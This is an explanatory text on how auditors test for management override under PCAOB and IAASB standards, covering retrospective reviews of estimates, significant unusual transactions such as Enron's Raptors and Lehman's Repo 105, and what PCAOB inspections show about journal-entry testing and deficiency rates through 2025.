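The American and international rules place the review of estimates at different points in the audit. The PCAOB treats it as a response to the risk of override. Paragraph .64 of AS 2401 directs auditors to select estimates in significant accounts and disclosures where they have already assessed a fraud risk.

In paragraph 28 of the revised ISA 240, the IAASB makes the retrospective review of estimates part of the earlier work of identifying fraud risks. Auditors do not need to suspect an estimate before reviewing its record, though they can adapt the review to the kind of estimate. If they find indicators of possible bias at any stage, paragraphs 50 and 51 require them to evaluate whether these may represent a risk of fraud, consider what the retrospective review revealed, and re-evaluate the estimates as a whole.

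The international order seems better at finding unexpected bias, because an auditor who reviews only suspicious estimates may never see the record that would have justified suspicion. The American order saves effort for the estimates that matter most, which is reasonable if the auditor's first assessment was good. American auditors also have a second chance to notice bias, because another PCAOB standard, AS 2810, requires them to consider bias across all the estimates when they evaluate the audit's results.

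### Five allowances that all prove too low

Suppose an auditor collects five years of bad-debt allowances, in millions of dollars. The last column is the difference between the reported profit and what it would have been with accurate allowances in every year.

| Year | Allowance | Debts that went unpaid | Shortfall | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
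| 3 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

All five allowances were too low. If the misses were independent of one another and equally likely to fall either way, the chance of this would be:

½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/32, or about 3%

Statisticians call this a sign test because it uses only the direction of each miss. Neither AS 2401 nor the revised ISA 240 prescribes it, but it is a convenient way to see how much a record of misses can prove.

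A shorter run of shortfalls is much weaker evidence. Three in a row would happen by chance 1 time in 8, and two would happen 1 time in 4. Paragraph .64 of AS 2401 requires a comparison only with the prior year's estimates. A single inaccurate estimate is always either too high or too low, so auditors who want to find a pattern need to keep the results of earlier reviews or look at several estimates in the same year.

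The inference of bias is also weaker when several misses share a cause. Suppose a recession began in year 3 and more customers than expected failed to pay in years 3, 4 and 5. Those three misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. If the auditor counts them as one, the record contains three independent misses instead of five, and the probability rises from 1/32 to 1/8. The auditor could check whether competitors' allowances also fell short, and whether managers raised their own once the recession was obvious. If managers were still using the old percentage in year 5, the recession would be a less convincing explanation for the shortfall.

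Honest estimates may not be too high as often as they are too low. Bad debts are often modest in most years and very large in a few, when an important customer fails. An allowance that is right on average would then be slightly too high in most years. If it were too high 70% of the time, an honest company would have five excessive allowances in a row about 17% of the time, but five that were too low only about 0.2% of the time.

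An auditor who examines many estimates will also find some patterns that arose by chance. If an honest company makes ten unrelated estimates a year, the chance that at least one of them falls short five years in a row is about 27%.

The chance that the managers are biased depends on how common bias is, so the figure of 1/32 does not mean there is a 3% chance they are unbiased. Suppose one company in ten has biased managers, whose allowances fall short 90% of the time. Among companies with five shortfalls in a row, about 68% would then have biased managers. If only one company in fifty had them, the figure would be about 28%. Even managers who are biased may be sincerely optimistic. The test result is a good reason to examine this year's allowance more closely, but it is not enough to accuse anyone.

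Auditors can use the sizes of the misses in that closer look. Over the five years, unpaid debts came to $13.2 million and allowances to $11.2 million. If managers now propose an allowance of $2.6 million, scaling it by the same ratio would give about $3.1 million.

### Why the direction may change

The last column of the table shows a limit of looking for misses in one direction. A low allowance raises this year's profit, but next year the company has to absorb the debts it failed to allow for. In year 3, the low allowance added $0.3 million to profit, while the shortfall from year 2 took away $0.4 million. Over all five years, the low allowances raised total profit by only $0.5 million. To keep raising profit, managers would have to make the shortfall larger every year.

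A manager who wants to improve reported earnings in one bad year would do better to set aside too much in good years and release the excess when needed. The IAASB describes this as smoothing earnings over two or more periods. The allowances would be too high in some years and too low in others, so a sign test might not detect the bias.

Under paragraph .27 of the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, if estimates move from one end of the reasonable range last year to the other end this year, auditors should evaluate whether managers are using the change to get a result they want, such as offsetting unexpectedly low earnings. An auditor could adapt the sign test by checking whether each miss moved profit in the direction managers needed that year. If the misses were random and independent, the chance of five matches in five years would again be 1/32.

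WorldCom's managers manipulated accruals in both ways, as Beresford and colleagues documented. Staff released some accruals without checking for an excess, and comparing those accruals with the later bills could have revealed that too little was left. But where staff saved a genuine excess for later, the same comparison would have made the accruals look cautious. To find that manipulation, an auditor would have had to ask when staff learned of the excess and why they waited to release it. A yearly comparison could also have missed transfers between quarters, though the XRB notes that auditors can do the review quarterly.

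### Bias among reasonable estimates

Managers can also bias the accounts through estimates that are each reasonable. Suppose the evidence supports an allowance between $2.5 million and $3.5 million, with $3 million best supported, and managers record $2.6 million. Under paragraph .13 of AS 2810, this is ordinarily not a misstatement, because the amount is reasonable. If they recorded $2.3 million, the misstatement would be $0.2 million, the difference from the nearest reasonable amount. The XRB is stricter when the evidence supports a single amount rather than a range, because it then treats any difference from that amount as a misstatement.

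Suppose managers make four such estimates, each $0.4 million more favourable than the best-supported figure. None is a misstatement, but together they raise profit by $1.6 million. Paragraph .27 requires auditors to consider whether this pattern indicates bias. If it does, the PCAOB requires them to evaluate whether the effect of the bias, combined with any uncorrected errors, makes the accounts materially wrong.

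According to the XRB, the range of reasonable estimates may be several times the amount that auditors consider material for the accounts as a whole. A range that wide may be appropriate, but it may also mean that the auditor needs better evidence. Without that evidence, managers could report either a good year or a bad one while staying inside the range.

### Indicators of possible bias

Auditors can sometimes see signs of bias before an outcome is known. In paragraph A150 of the revised ISA 240, the IAASB gives two examples:

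- Managers change a method, an important assumption, a source or the data they select, without new circumstances or new information to justify it.
- Managers adjust the output of a model in a way that is not appropriate under the accounting rules.

For instance, a company might have always estimated bad debts from three years of payment records. This year, its managers use only the last twelve months, when customers paid unusually well. The change may be sensible if the company has recently stopped selling to risky customers, but the auditor should be suspicious if nothing has changed except the bonus target.

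Suppose a bank's model predicts $8.1 million of losses on its loans, and managers adjust this down by $1.5 million because they expect the economy to improve. The model already includes an economic forecast, so they have counted the same good news twice. Some adjustments are legitimate, because a model may lack recent information. The auditor would want to know whether managers also adjust the model's output when the news is bad.

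Managers can also show bias in how they respond to the audit. The PCAOB treats it as a form of bias if managers make the corrections that would raise earnings but not the ones that would lower them, or if they respond to the auditor's list of errors by finding new adjustments that offset those errors. In the second case, the auditor has to find out why nobody noticed the errors behind the new adjustments earlier.

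The XRB points out that indicators of bias are not misstatements in themselves. The IAASB suggests that auditors follow them up by using software to see where managers' figures fall within the range of acceptable outcomes, or to trace the activity in an estimate's account through the year. If the bias may be intentional, the IAASB also suggests involving people with forensic skills, who might interview staff or review internal messages. Messages written while managers were choosing a figure are probably the best evidence of why they chose it.

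### The hindsight objection

The auditor uses the outcomes of last year's estimates to decide how far to trust this year's. The standard-setters say this review does not reopen judgments that were reasonable given the information available at the time. Otherwise, because it starts from the outcome, the review could easily blame a manager unfairly for failing to foresee a recession. In AS 2401, the PCAOB specifically tells auditors that the review is not meant to question their own judgments from the prior year.

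The reassurance probably also has a practical purpose. The audit firm that reviews last year's allowance is often the one that approved it. If every inaccurate estimate counted as a failed audit, the firm would have a strong reason not to find any.

However, auditors can still challenge some old estimates. According to the XRB, a difference between an estimate and the outcome may be a misstatement if it arises from information that managers had, or could reasonably have obtained, when they finalised the accounts. Suppose a company finalises its accounts in March, and a customer owing it $1 million fails in June. The company's allowance for bad debts was reasonable if nobody could have foreseen the failure, but it was probably wrong if the customer had written in February to say that it could not pay.

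People may find this distinction hard to apply once they know the outcome. Duh and Lin (2010), in *Outcome Knowledge, Experience, and Judges’ Evaluation of Audit Quality*, found that judges in Taiwan who knew the outcome rated an audit's quality significantly lower than those who did not. More experienced judges were less affected. The study is only indirect evidence about auditors evaluating managers, because the judges were evaluating auditors. Still, it suggests that an instruction to ignore hindsight may not be enough.

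Reviewing several years of estimates gives some protection against hindsight, which can make any single miss seem foreseeable but does not change whether the allowance was too high or too low. An auditor can count the misses in each direction without deciding what anyone should have predicted.

### Whether the review changes auditors' judgments

Experiments suggest auditors respond to the record of past estimates, but sometimes in the wrong way. Backof, Martin and Thayer (2020), in *How Do Look-Back Analyses and Evidence Specificity Affect Auditors' Planning Judgments?*, tested whether the direction in which a past estimate missed the actual result affected auditors' trust in managers' estimates. When the evidence about the miss was specific, auditors considered the estimation process least reliable if the miss suited managers' incentives, and most reliable if it went against them. When the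 evidence was less specific, the direction made no difference.

Even auditors who considered the process unreliable did not assess a high risk of misstatement. In a follow-up experiment, Backof and colleagues gave auditors procedures for dealing with different levels of risk, and those who rated the process less reliable then tended to rate the risk higher. This may be because auditors are reluctant to report a risk if they do not know what to do about it.

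An estimate can be badly wrong even when the manager is honest, and concentrating on bias may make auditors less alert to such errors. *Does emphasizing management bias decrease auditors' sensitivity to measurement imprecision?* describes an experiment in which participants played a simplified version of an auditor's role. When managers had relatively weak incentives to bias their reports, a one-sided emphasis on bias made participants less vigilant.

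A clean record can also make auditors too trusting. Bhattacharjee, Moreno and Wright found this in an experiment with 63 senior auditors, reported in *The Impact of Prior Estimate Accuracy and Evidence Strength on Auditors’ Scrutiny*. The auditors evaluated a hypothetical client's investment whose value depended on inputs that nobody could observe in a market. In half of the experimental conditions, the client's estimates for other, unrelated investments had needed no material adjustment. In the other half, they had needed material adjustment. The client supported its discount rate by comparing the investment with three other companies. The company with the most aggressive rate was only slightly similar to the investment, or hardly similar at all.

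Auditors with the inaccurate client said they would scrutinise its inputs more closely, which is how the retrospective review should work. But auditors with the accurate client rated the same evidence more reasonable and accepted a more aggressive discount rate. They rated the weak comparison about the same as the somewhat better one, while auditors with the inaccurate client distinguished between the two. Ten audit partners whom Bhattacharjee and colleagues consulted separately had all said that the client's history would not change how they rated this evidence.

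Each version of the experiment had only about 16 auditors. The history also concerned different investments, so auditors might behave differently when reviewing the record of a single recurring estimate. Still, if accurate estimates make auditors less critical of later evidence, a patient manager could exploit this by estimating small items carefully for several years and then biasing a large one.

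## Examining significant unusual transactions

Managers can also falsify the accounts through a real transaction. Suppose a manufacturer sells a warehouse to a partnership on 29 December, records a profit of $10 million, and buys the warehouse back in January at the same price. The contract is genuine, the cash arrives, the journal entry matches both, and no estimate is involved. But the company is no better off than it was before the sale. To discover this, an auditor has to ask why the company made the sale.

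For this reason, the last procedure the PCAOB prescribes against override is to examine the business purpose of significant unusual transactions. Under paragraph .66 of AS 2401, whether a transaction is outside the normal course of business depends on the company. Selling a building is normal for a property developer but may be unusual for a manufacturer. An ordinary kind of transaction can also be unusual because of its size or timing, such as a sale ten times the usual size on the last day of a quarter.

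### How auditors find them

Auditors ask managers and others about unusual transactions, and learn how the company accounts for and controls them. Managers may leave out important ones, so the PCAOB also directs auditors to use information from the rest of the audit, such as board minutes and journal entry tests. If the minutes show that directors approved the sale of a warehouse, but no manager mentioned the sale, the auditor has found an unusual transaction and has reason to doubt the managers' answers.

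Auditors also have to watch for signs of related parties that managers have not disclosed. A related party is a person or organisation with close enough ties to the company to influence its dealings, such as a director, a director's spouse, or a business that either of them controls. Dealing with one is often harmless, and many small companies rent their offices from the founder. But independent parties bargain against each other, so the price they agree on is some evidence of what an asset is worth. If the finance director secretly owns part of the partnership that bought the warehouse, the price is very weak evidence of the warehouse's value.

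### Establishing the business purpose

Paragraph .66A requires auditors to find out the business purpose of each transaction they identify, or establish that it has none. They read the underlying documents and check whether the terms fit what managers told them. For example, a clause allowing the company to repurchase the warehouse in January would be hard to reconcile with managers' statement that the company no longer needed it.

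Auditors also determine whether the right people approved the transaction under the company's policies. They evaluate whether the other party can meet its obligations, such as unpaid balances, loan commitments and guarantees. If the partnership owes $10 million and has only $200,000, it may never pay, or someone else, possibly the company itself, may be planning to supply the money.

Under another PCAOB standard, AS 2310, auditors should also consider confirming the riskiest terms directly with the other party where the risk requires it. This could reveal a side agreement, which the parties keep out of the main contract and sometimes never write down. For example, a customer might sign an ordinary purchase order after a manager has promised orally that the customer can return everything in January.

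### Signs of a fraudulent purpose

Paragraph .67 lists nine matters that auditors should evaluate. One is whether the transaction is overly complex, for example because it involves several companies in the same group. Complexity may have a legitimate reason, such as tax, but it also makes the money harder to trace.

Four of the matters concern the other party:

- It may be a related party whose accounts the company does not combine with its own.
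- It may be a related party that managers had not disclosed to the auditor.
- It may be unable to support the transaction without help from the company or the company's related parties.
- It may fall just outside the definition of a related party, but still be able to negotiate terms that a clearly independent party might not get. A manager who knows the definition could choose such a party deliberately.

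Auditors also evaluate whether the transaction has any commercial or economic substance, considering linked transactions together. The December sale of the warehouse and the January purchase each look real separately, but examining them together shows that nothing changed.

The auditor then considers whether the transaction helps the company meet a financial target, and whether managers care more about a particular accounting treatment than about the economics of the deal. Neither proves fraud, since any profitable sale helps meet a profit target. The evidence is stronger if managers would have had no reason to make the deal without the accounting benefit.

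Finally, auditors evaluate whether managers have discussed the transaction with the board or one of its committees. Keeping it from the board is a bad sign, but discussing it is only weakly reassuring, because the directors may know only what managers chose to tell them.

Paragraph 52 of the IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025) requires a similar evaluation of the business rationale, but does not itself set out steps like those in .66A. The six indicators in paragraph A153 are guidance. Most match the PCAOB's list, but they do not include meeting a financial target.

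The two lists also treat related parties differently. The PCAOB wants auditors to consider the involvement of an unconsolidated related party even if the company's directors have approved the transaction. The IAASB's corresponding indicator applies only if the directors have not properly reviewed or approved it. An auditor could argue that a careless review was not proper, but might just accept the directors' approval.

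### Enron's Raptor I

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, soon after it revealed large losses and accounting errors involving partnerships run by its own staff. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, managed the most important ones. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), three Enron directors, examined these dealings in the *Report of Investigation*. They could not compel anyone to testify. Fastow answered almost no questions, and Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, let them see only some of its working papers. Winokur had chaired the board's finance committee during the transactions, so Powers and Troubh alone evaluated the board's conduct.

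Enron owned stakes in other companies, and its profit fell when those stakes lost value. A company can hedge this kind of risk by paying an outsider to bear the losses. In April 2000, Enron set up an arrangement called Raptor I, in which a new entity named Talon would serve as the outsider. Enron gave Talon Enron shares and rights to more, worth about $537 million before a discount for restrictions on selling them. LJM2, a partnership that Fastow managed, invested $30 million in Talon.

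LJM2's investment allowed Enron to treat Talon as independent. The accounting rules of the time required an outside owner to control such an entity and keep an investment of at least 3% of its assets at risk. If one of Enron's stakes lost $100 million, Talon would owe Enron $100 million, and Enron could record a gain that cancelled the loss. But Talon would have to pay mostly with the shares Enron had given it, so Enron was still bearing its own losses.

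LJM2 took little risk either. Enron paid Talon $41 million for an option that would be worth exercising only if Enron's own share price fell substantially. Under an unwritten understanding, Talon could not begin hedging until LJM2 had received $41 million. LJM2 therefore got back its $30 million and another $11 million within months, but the accountants still counted the $30 million as at risk.

Talon then agreed to cover about $734 million of Enron's investments. All the contracts were dated 3 August 2000, although many were not final until mid-September. Shares in Avici Systems, one of the companies Enron had invested in, reached their highest price ever on 3 August. By using that date, Enron offset nearly $75 million of losses in its quarterly accounts. Powers and colleagues found no direct evidence of why Enron chose that date.

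Enron created three more Raptors. In the last two quarters of 2000, these vehicles accounted for $532 million of its $650 million in pre-tax earnings. The arrangement failed when Enron's share price and its investments fell together, leaving the Raptors unable to pay. Enron closed them in September 2001 and announced a $544 million charge the next month.

### What Andersen could have seen

American auditors did not have to apply the nine factors in 2000, but the list is useful for working out what Andersen could have noticed. Andersen had charged over $1 million for helping to structure the Raptors, so it knew more about them than an auditor normally would.

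Enron's transactions with the LJM partnerships were obviously complex. They also clearly involved an unconsolidated related party, because Enron had publicly disclosed the partnerships and its board had approved Fastow's role in them. It was harder to see that Michael Kopper, an Enron employee who reported to Fastow, had secretly invested in LJM2. But Enron's internal approval sheet named Kopper as LJM2's negotiator, which would have given an auditor reason to ask about him.

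Andersen could also have seen that Talon depended on Enron. Apart from Enron's shares, Talon initially had only $71 million, of which $41 million was Enron's payment for the option. The factor about parties just outside the definition of a related party did not apply, because LJM2 was a related party. But LJM2's terms were suspiciously generous. By comparing two documents, an auditor could have found that managers told the directors LJM2 would be entitled to a return of 30% a year, while an internal summary projected 76.8%.

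The Raptors' structure showed that they lacked economic substance, but it did not reveal the unwritten understanding or the false dates. An auditor who looked up Avici's share price might have become suspicious of the August date. By the end of the year, the Raptors' share of earnings also showed how much Enron needed them to support its results.

Managers made little effort to hide their emphasis on accounting. They offered the directors "P&L protection" (protection of reported profit and loss) and named "accounting scrutiny" as a risk. The corporate secretary wrote in her notes on the presentation: "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility." Andersen may never have seen her notes, but it could have asked for the presentation.

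The last factor would have counted in Enron's favour, because managers had discussed Raptor I with the board. Andersen could therefore have seen at least six warning signs by the time it audited the 2000 accounts. It approved the accounting anyway. It had helped to design the Raptors, so it would have had to question its own advice.

### When an unusual transaction becomes routine

The procedure may also miss a transaction that a company repeats often enough to make it seem normal. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) examines the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers for an American bankruptcy court. Banks often borrow cash for a few days by handing over securities and agreeing to buy them back, an arrangement called a repo. In a version known as Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash, and used this larger margin to justify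 recording a sale instead of a loan. It used the cash to pay other debts, then borrowed money a few days into the next quarter to buy the securities back.

This lowered Lehman's reported leverage, the ratio of its assets to its capital, when investors were worried about it. Suppose a bank has net assets of $360 billion and capital of $20 billion, so its leverage is 18. If it temporarily removes $40 billion of assets and an equal amount of debt, its leverage falls to 16. At the end of May 2008, Lehman removed about $50 billion of assets and reported a ratio of 12.1 instead of 13.9.

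Repo 105 closely resembles the PCAOB's example of a transaction made just before the end of a period and unwound just after it. It also cost more than an ordinary repo. But Lehman had used it since about 2001, so managers could present it as normal business. They set rules requiring steady use during the month and capping month-end use at 120% of the daily average. Valukas could find no reason for the limits except to avoid attracting attention. Lehman did not follow these rules, and its use of Repo 105 rose sharply at the end of each quarter. An auditor could have found this by comparing quarter-end use with use on ordinary days.

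### Authorised but not legitimate

Checking approvals is most useful when one is missing or late. The closing documents for Raptor I were dated 18 April 2000, but the board did not approve it until 2 May. Managers signed the approval sheet between 22 May and 12 June, and the line for Enron's president, Jeffrey Skilling, stayed blank. An auditor could have challenged the late approvals and the missing signature, but Enron would still have been hedging with its own shares even if everyone had signed on time.

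An approval means more if the people who gave it understood the transaction and were independent of the people who wanted it. Richard Causey, Enron's chief accounting officer, was responsible for reviewing transactions with LJM2 on Enron's behalf. He also helped present Raptor I to the finance committee, assured the committee that Andersen was comfortable with the plan, and signed Raptor I's hedging contracts for Enron. Powers and Troubh concluded that many directors did not understand the transactions they approved. The transactions probably received much less independent scrutiny than one would expect from the number of approvals.

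Lehman also had a written policy for Repo 105 and a legal opinion supporting it. A London law firm wrote the opinion under English law because Lehman could not find an American firm willing to provide one. Valukas did not decide whether Repo 105 complied with the accounting standard, because Lehman's reports could have misled investors even if it did.

The main weakness of checking authorisation is that the managers under suspicion may be the people whose approval the policy requires. Checking for their signatures can reveal that a junior employee acted without permission, but it cannot clear the managers themselves. The same would apply if an AI laboratory's leaders approved an unusual training run.

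### What auditors can do when managers are the approvers

Auditors can look for evidence from people the managers do not control. In 1997, Enron needed outside investment in an entity called Chewco, which Kopper managed. Barclays Bank provided $11.4 million that Enron treated as an owner's investment, but the bank received $6.6 million in cash as security, so much of its money was not at risk. Andersen's chief executive later testified that the firm had not known about the security. Andersen might well have found out by asking Barclays to confirm the terms, including any security, since the bank had no obvious reason to hide them.

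Asking LJM2 to confirm the terms of Raptor I would have been less useful, because Fastow managed LJM2 and could have given a false answer. LJM2's outside investors might have been a better source, because Fastow told them in April 2001 that LJM2 had already recovered its investment and earned a return. But an auditor cannot force outsiders to answer, and the LJM partnerships refused to give documents even to the investigators from Enron's board.

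Employees who did not design the transaction may also help auditors. In September 2000, Stuart Zisman, a lawyer in an Enron division, warned in a memo that most of the investments going into the Raptors were bad, and that this could make the accounts look "cooked". He later told senior lawyers that he did not know whether managers had chosen only bad investments. An auditor could have followed up on his concern, which was not proof, by checking how managers had chosen the investments.

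The PCAOB directs auditors who find evidence of fraud by senior managers to report it to the audit committee before they issue their opinion. The IAASB suggests that auditors ordinarily take their questions at least one level above the people who seem to be involved, which means the board if the chief executive is one of them. Auditors must also discuss with the directors what further work the audit needs.

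Examining a transaction can help even if the directors have already approved it, because they may not know all the facts. Enron's managers had not told its directors that LJM2 would receive at least $41 million from Raptor I. Andersen's partners also had serious reservations about Enron's related-party transactions, but according to Powers and colleagues, the firm apparently did not share them with the audit committee.

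Lehman's directors did not know about Repo 105. Accountancy Age reported in *Report claims E&Y knew about Repo transactions* (2010) that the lead partner at Ernst & Young, Lehman's auditor, knew about the transactions but said he had not approved them. Valukas found enough evidence to support a negligence claim against the firm, partly for failing to inform the audit committee. If a committee does nothing, the auditor can resign and in some circumstances must report to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

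Auditors can also challenge the accounts without proving what managers intended. Paragraph .67A of AS 2401 requires them to evaluate whether the company has properly accounted for a significant unusual transaction and disclosed the information readers need. According to its working papers, Ernst & Young usually treated an item as material if it changed Lehman's leverage ratio by 0.1. Repo 105 changed the ratio by 1.7 to 1.9. If Lehman had been required to publish the ratio with and without Repo 105, it would have had little reason to pay extra for the transactions.

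## What inspections and research show about these procedures in practice

The failures at WorldCom, Enron and Lehman are famous, so they reveal little about how auditors usually test for management override. The best evidence on ordinary audits comes from inspectors who read the auditors' files. In the United States, PCAOB inspectors have found serious deficiencies in a falling share of audits since 2023, but they still often find poor testing of journal entries. They mainly check whether auditors did the required work, which is much easier to determine than whether that work would catch a dishonest manager.

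### How the PCAOB inspects audits

The PCAOB annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. In 2024, it inspected 171 firms and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits, according to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

An inspection takes place after the auditor has issued an opinion. Inspectors choose certain areas of the audit, read the auditor's working papers on them, and interview the people who did the work. They favour complex areas, areas with a high risk of misstatement, and areas where auditors have often failed before, but they also include some routine ones. If they still see a problem after discussing it with the audit firm, they describe it in writing and the firm can respond.

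The firm cannot influence which audits the inspectors review. Each year from 2022 to 2024, inspectors at annually inspected firms chose about three-quarters of the audits they reviewed based on risk, and most of the rest at random.

Because inspectors rely on the auditor's files, a firm could try to hide a neglected test by adding the paperwork later. The PCAOB has decided to give auditors 14 days instead of 45 to complete their files after issuing an opinion, partly to leave less opportunity for improper changes.

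### What a Part I.A deficiency means

A Part I.A deficiency, named for the part of the inspection report where it appears, is a finding that the auditor issued its opinion without sufficient evidence. The opinion may be on the accounts or, at larger companies, on the internal controls over financial reporting.

If an auditor relies on a company's inventory list without checking that it is accurate, the accounts may still be correct, but the auditor doesn't have enough evidence to say so. Inspectors usually can't tell whether the accounts are wrong either, because they have only the auditor's incomplete evidence. The audit firm often does more work afterwards, which may confirm its opinion or uncover an error.

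Part I.B of an inspection report covers other breaches of PCAOB standards, and Part I.C covers breaches of the rules on auditors' independence. The deficiency rates that the PCAOB and the press usually quote count only audits with a finding in Part I.A. Depending on the facts, inspectors may put a failure to test journal entries in Part I.B, so an auditor could neglect a required procedure against management override without affecting the published rate. In 2024, auditors' consideration of fraud was one of the two most common subjects of Part I.B findings.

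### Five common failures in testing journal entries

In January 2025 guidance, PCAOB staff reported that they were still finding many deficiencies in how auditors test journal entries. They described five that were common at firms that audit smaller public companies, each of which would give a dishonest manager a different opportunity.

Inspectors have found that some auditors don't learn how the company records and controls entries. An auditor who doesn't know who normally posts entries can't recognise an unusual name. In 2024, inspectors also found that auditors of internal controls at smaller companies had overlooked the risk that one person could prepare and post entries without approval or other oversight, and so could falsify the ledger alone.

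In some of the audits inspected in 2024, the auditor did nothing to identify and select journal entries to test for fraud. An auditor may examine hundreds of invoices to check expenses and assume that this covers journal entries too. But a false entry may have no invoice, in which case a sample of invoices would miss it. Such an audit could have missed even an entry as conspicuous as WorldCom's $560 million.

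Some auditors do not test whether the population of entries is complete. If a manager has removed the false entries from the list, even a careful search of the rest will not find them. Skipping the test is hard to excuse, because software can do the arithmetic.

**Auditors sometimes test only some of the entries that meet their own criteria, or none, without a good reason.** In the earlier example of a filtered ledger, an auditor who examined 60 of the 400 remaining entries had about an 81% chance of selecting at least one false entry. Examining only 10 would reduce that chance to about 23%, and it could be lower still if a team short of time chose the entries with the best paperwork.

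Some auditors do not explain how they chose their criteria for selecting journal entries to test. The PCAOB staff specifically mention the choice between manual and automated entries. If an auditor excludes all automated entries out of habit, a manager can avoid the test by having a programmer change the accounting software. Reusing last year's criteria without reconsidering them has a similar weakness, because managers may have worked out what they were.

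Inspectors can spot a missing explanation more easily than a poor one. An auditor who plausibly defends weak filters in writing may pass an inspection, even though the explanation doesn't help the filters catch any more fraud. The PCAOB staff warn auditors never to treat fraud procedures as a checklist, but inspections probably encourage them to do so to some extent.

Some firms have found ways to reduce these failures. They have IT specialists identify automated entries, and they use standard templates that both the partner in charge and a second reviewer must check. Some also review the journal entry work before issuing the opinion, while there is still time to repeat it.

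### How widespread the failures are

The problem has lasted for years. In its 2022 statement on fraud detection, the SEC listed insufficient journal entry testing among the deficiencies PCAOB inspectors had found. It also mentioned auditors who responded to fraud risks only by asking questions.

The most recent evidence specifically about journal entries comes from audits of brokers and dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. The PCAOB reviewed 103 of these audits in 2025. King & Spalding's *PCAOB Publishes Annual Report on Broker-Dealer Audits* (2026) lists journal entries among the three areas with the most deficiencies, along with revenue and the evaluation of audit results. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found at least one fault, in journal entries or another area, in 66%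 of the audits, down from more than 75% in 2024.

None of these figures gives the share of audits that fail to meet AS 2401. For 2024, the PCAOB broke down fraud deficiencies by the requirement breached, but did not publish the number of audits with such a deficiency. We can therefore say that poor journal entry testing is common, but not what percentage of audits it affects.

### Less evidence on estimates and unusual transactions

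Inspectors regularly find weak work on accounting estimates. In some audits in 2024, the auditor evaluated the main assumptions behind an estimate only by reading the company's own memos. The PCAOB suggests that auditors may anchor on managers' figures and give too much weight to evidence that supports them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment points to a related weakness, since auditors were less critical of a client with a record of accurate estimates.

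These findings mostly concern how auditors test the current year's estimates and reveal little about the retrospective review of past estimates. Six of the PCAOB's eight examples of fraud deficiencies from 2024 concern journal entries, and none concerns the retrospective review or significant unusual transactions.

Auditors may perform those two procedures better, or inspectors may find faults in them harder to establish. An inspector can quickly see that nobody tested a list of entries for completeness. Criticising an auditor's view of why a company sold a warehouse means questioning a judgment that the auditor may reasonably defend. Some companies also have no significant unusual transactions for the auditor to examine.

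Inspectors also review areas that seem routine or that they seldom inspect. In 2024, about 10% of these reviews found a deficiency, mostly concerning accruals, debt, equity and expenses. Dishonest managers can misuse even simple accounts, as WorldCom's did with accruals.

### Deficiency rates since 2023

The table shows the percentage of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency. The rates cover every area of the audit, including many unrelated to management override. The 2023 figures come from the PCAOB, and the later ones from *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026). The Big Four are Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC, and the six largest firms also include BDO and Grant Thornton.

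| Audit firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest American firms | 34% | 26% | 13% |
| Other American firms inspected every year | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| Other American firms inspected at least every three years | 65% | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 35% | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 81% | 76% | 58% |

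The PCAOB originally estimated the overall rate for 2024 at 39%, before it had completed all the inspections.

The overall deficiency rate gives every audit equal weight, regardless of the company's size. Companies audited by the Big Four make up about 80% of the market value of listed American companies, so most of investors' money is in companies whose auditors have lower deficiency rates. But many smaller companies, where override is often easiest, use smaller audit firms, whose rates are much higher.

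Inspectors deliberately look for difficult audits, so these rates are also not estimates for all audits. In 2024, the PCAOB expected Part I.A findings in about 37% of the audits it chose for their risk, but in only about 19% of those it chose at random. In 2023, the two figures were 40% and 39%. The random samples are fairly small, so chance may explain part of the change.

### Whether audits really improved in 2025

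The Big Four's rate fell from 20% to 8% in one year. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), questions whether better audits can explain this. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the rate would have been about 17%. Ernst & Young's rate fell even faster, from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. With 64 audits inspected at each firm, the post estimates that a fall like Ernst & Young's would happen by chance about once in 6,000 times. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this estimate can't show whether the auditors or the inspectors changed.

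The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut the regulator's budget, and required it to reduce its staff. The blog post suggests that the new board, or the SEC itself, may have removed findings that inspectors had proposed. An audit firm can privately contest a draft report with the board, then ask the SEC to review the final version before publication.

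The post's theory is based mainly on the dates of the reports. All four reports on the 2024 inspections had the same date, while those on the 2025 inspections were dated from 21 May to 22 July 2026. This could mean that some firms had challenged the inspection findings, but a challenge may be justified, and the delay may have had another cause. The post describes its theory as speculation about a process that the public can't see.

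The decline also seems to have begun before the new leadership arrived. In September 2025, the PCAOB's acting chair, George Botic, said that early results for the six largest firms showed fewer Part I.A deficiencies than in 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025) reported that he credited the firms' efforts over several years. The present chair, Demetrios Logothetis, took office in February 2026. However, an early decline is equally consistent with a final rate of 14% or 8%, so it doesn't rule out later changes to the findings.

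The PCAOB reported that the firms' changes included more work on site, more training for junior staff, and closer supervision. These steps could plausibly improve their audits. The Big Four's rate had also been low before. It was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, before reaching 26% in 2022.

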